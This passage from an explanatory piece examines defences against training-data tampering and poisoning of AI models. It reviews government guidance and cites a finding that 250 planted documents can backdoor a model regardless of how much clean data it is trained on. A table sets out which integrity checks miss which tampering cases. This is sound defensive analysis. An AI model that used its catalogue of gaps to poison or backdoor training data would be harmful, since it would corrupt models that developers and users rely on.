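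The guidance from NSA and its partners lists ten practices, from tracking where data came from to securely erasing old drives. Several of them together would protect a training record from the time it arrives. The organisation should inspect a dataset before accepting it, sign it on arrival and store it in a signed database that only allows additions. Before each training run, it should verify the database's certificate. If this check fails, they recommend stopping the run and auditing the whole database for changes.

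This is much stricter than the default settings of Hugging Face Datasets or MosaicML's Streaming. It would catch an edit made after the dataset arrives and before training starts, but not one made during training. Under the guidance, someone who permanently crops or resizes a picture should create a new database entry, but no entry is needed when the loader does so temporarily. A tampered loader would therefore leave no trace in the database.

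The guidance also recommends signatures that could withstand a quantum computer, which might one day forge the signatures in common use. Sentry uses ECDSA, a common method that lacks this protection.

For link lists such as LAION's, the agencies recommend checking a hash for each item. They acknowledge that this doesn't work for pages a crawler collects directly, because there is no approved original to hash. They suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. This would also discard most pictures that appear only once. The agencies advise organisations without the resources to examine web-crawled data to avoid using it for now.

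The guidance's suggestion to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples with clean data, so that the model "forgets" them, now looks unreliable. Five months after the guidance was published, Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents worked about equally well even when a model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. A backdoor may also leave normal performance unchanged, so it may not cause the sudden changes in performance that the guidance treats as a likely sign of an attack.

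### Which check catches which change

The table compares four checks. A program verifies the CRC every time it reads a record, but verifies the trusted hash and the signature only at download. The check at load compares records with a signed hash in accelerator memory, as Sentry does. The entries are inferences from how the checks work and assume that the checks are turned on.

| Case | CRC | Trusted hash | Signature | Check at load |
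|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault garbles a shard before or during download | Caught, with about 1 miss in 4.3 billion | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Someone edits the remote shard and recomputes its CRCs | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Someone restores an old version with its old signature | Missed | Caught | Missed, unless the user checks the version | Missed, unless the user checks the version |
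| Someone steals the signing key and signs altered data | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| A fault garbles the local copy after download | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Someone edits the local copy after download | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A tampered loader alters records in memory | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught only if the check comes later and the attacker cannot change it |
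| A tampered loader changes the order of records | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed by a sum of hashes |
| A defective processor writes a wrong token before signing | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Someone plants false documents before signing | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Each check misses at least one case that another catches. Only the trusted hash still works after someone steals a signing key, but it has to run again after the download to catch later changes. A CRC takes little enough computation to run at every read and catches most of the accidents that happen after a hash check, even though it looks weak in this table.

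### Data that was wrong before anyone signed it

The cases in the last two rows are the hardest to deal with, because the expected value is computed from bad data. If a crawler collects 250 planted documents and the project then signs the corpus, every later check will confirm that the planted documents are intact. A signature identifies who vouched for the data, and an honest publisher can unknowingly vouch for false data.

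Signing the original text as soon as it arrives helps a project find errors made during preparation, because the project can later convert a trusted copy into tokens again and compare the new shards with the old ones. The comparison cannot reveal a document planted in the original text, because both runs will convert it correctly.

Finding such documents requires judging their content, which the 2025 guidance calls "a best-effort endeavor" for which it cannot prescribe exact methods. Hashes become useful again once someone has identified a planted document. If the developers recorded which shards went into each training run, they can identify which of their models were trained on that document and retrain them without it.
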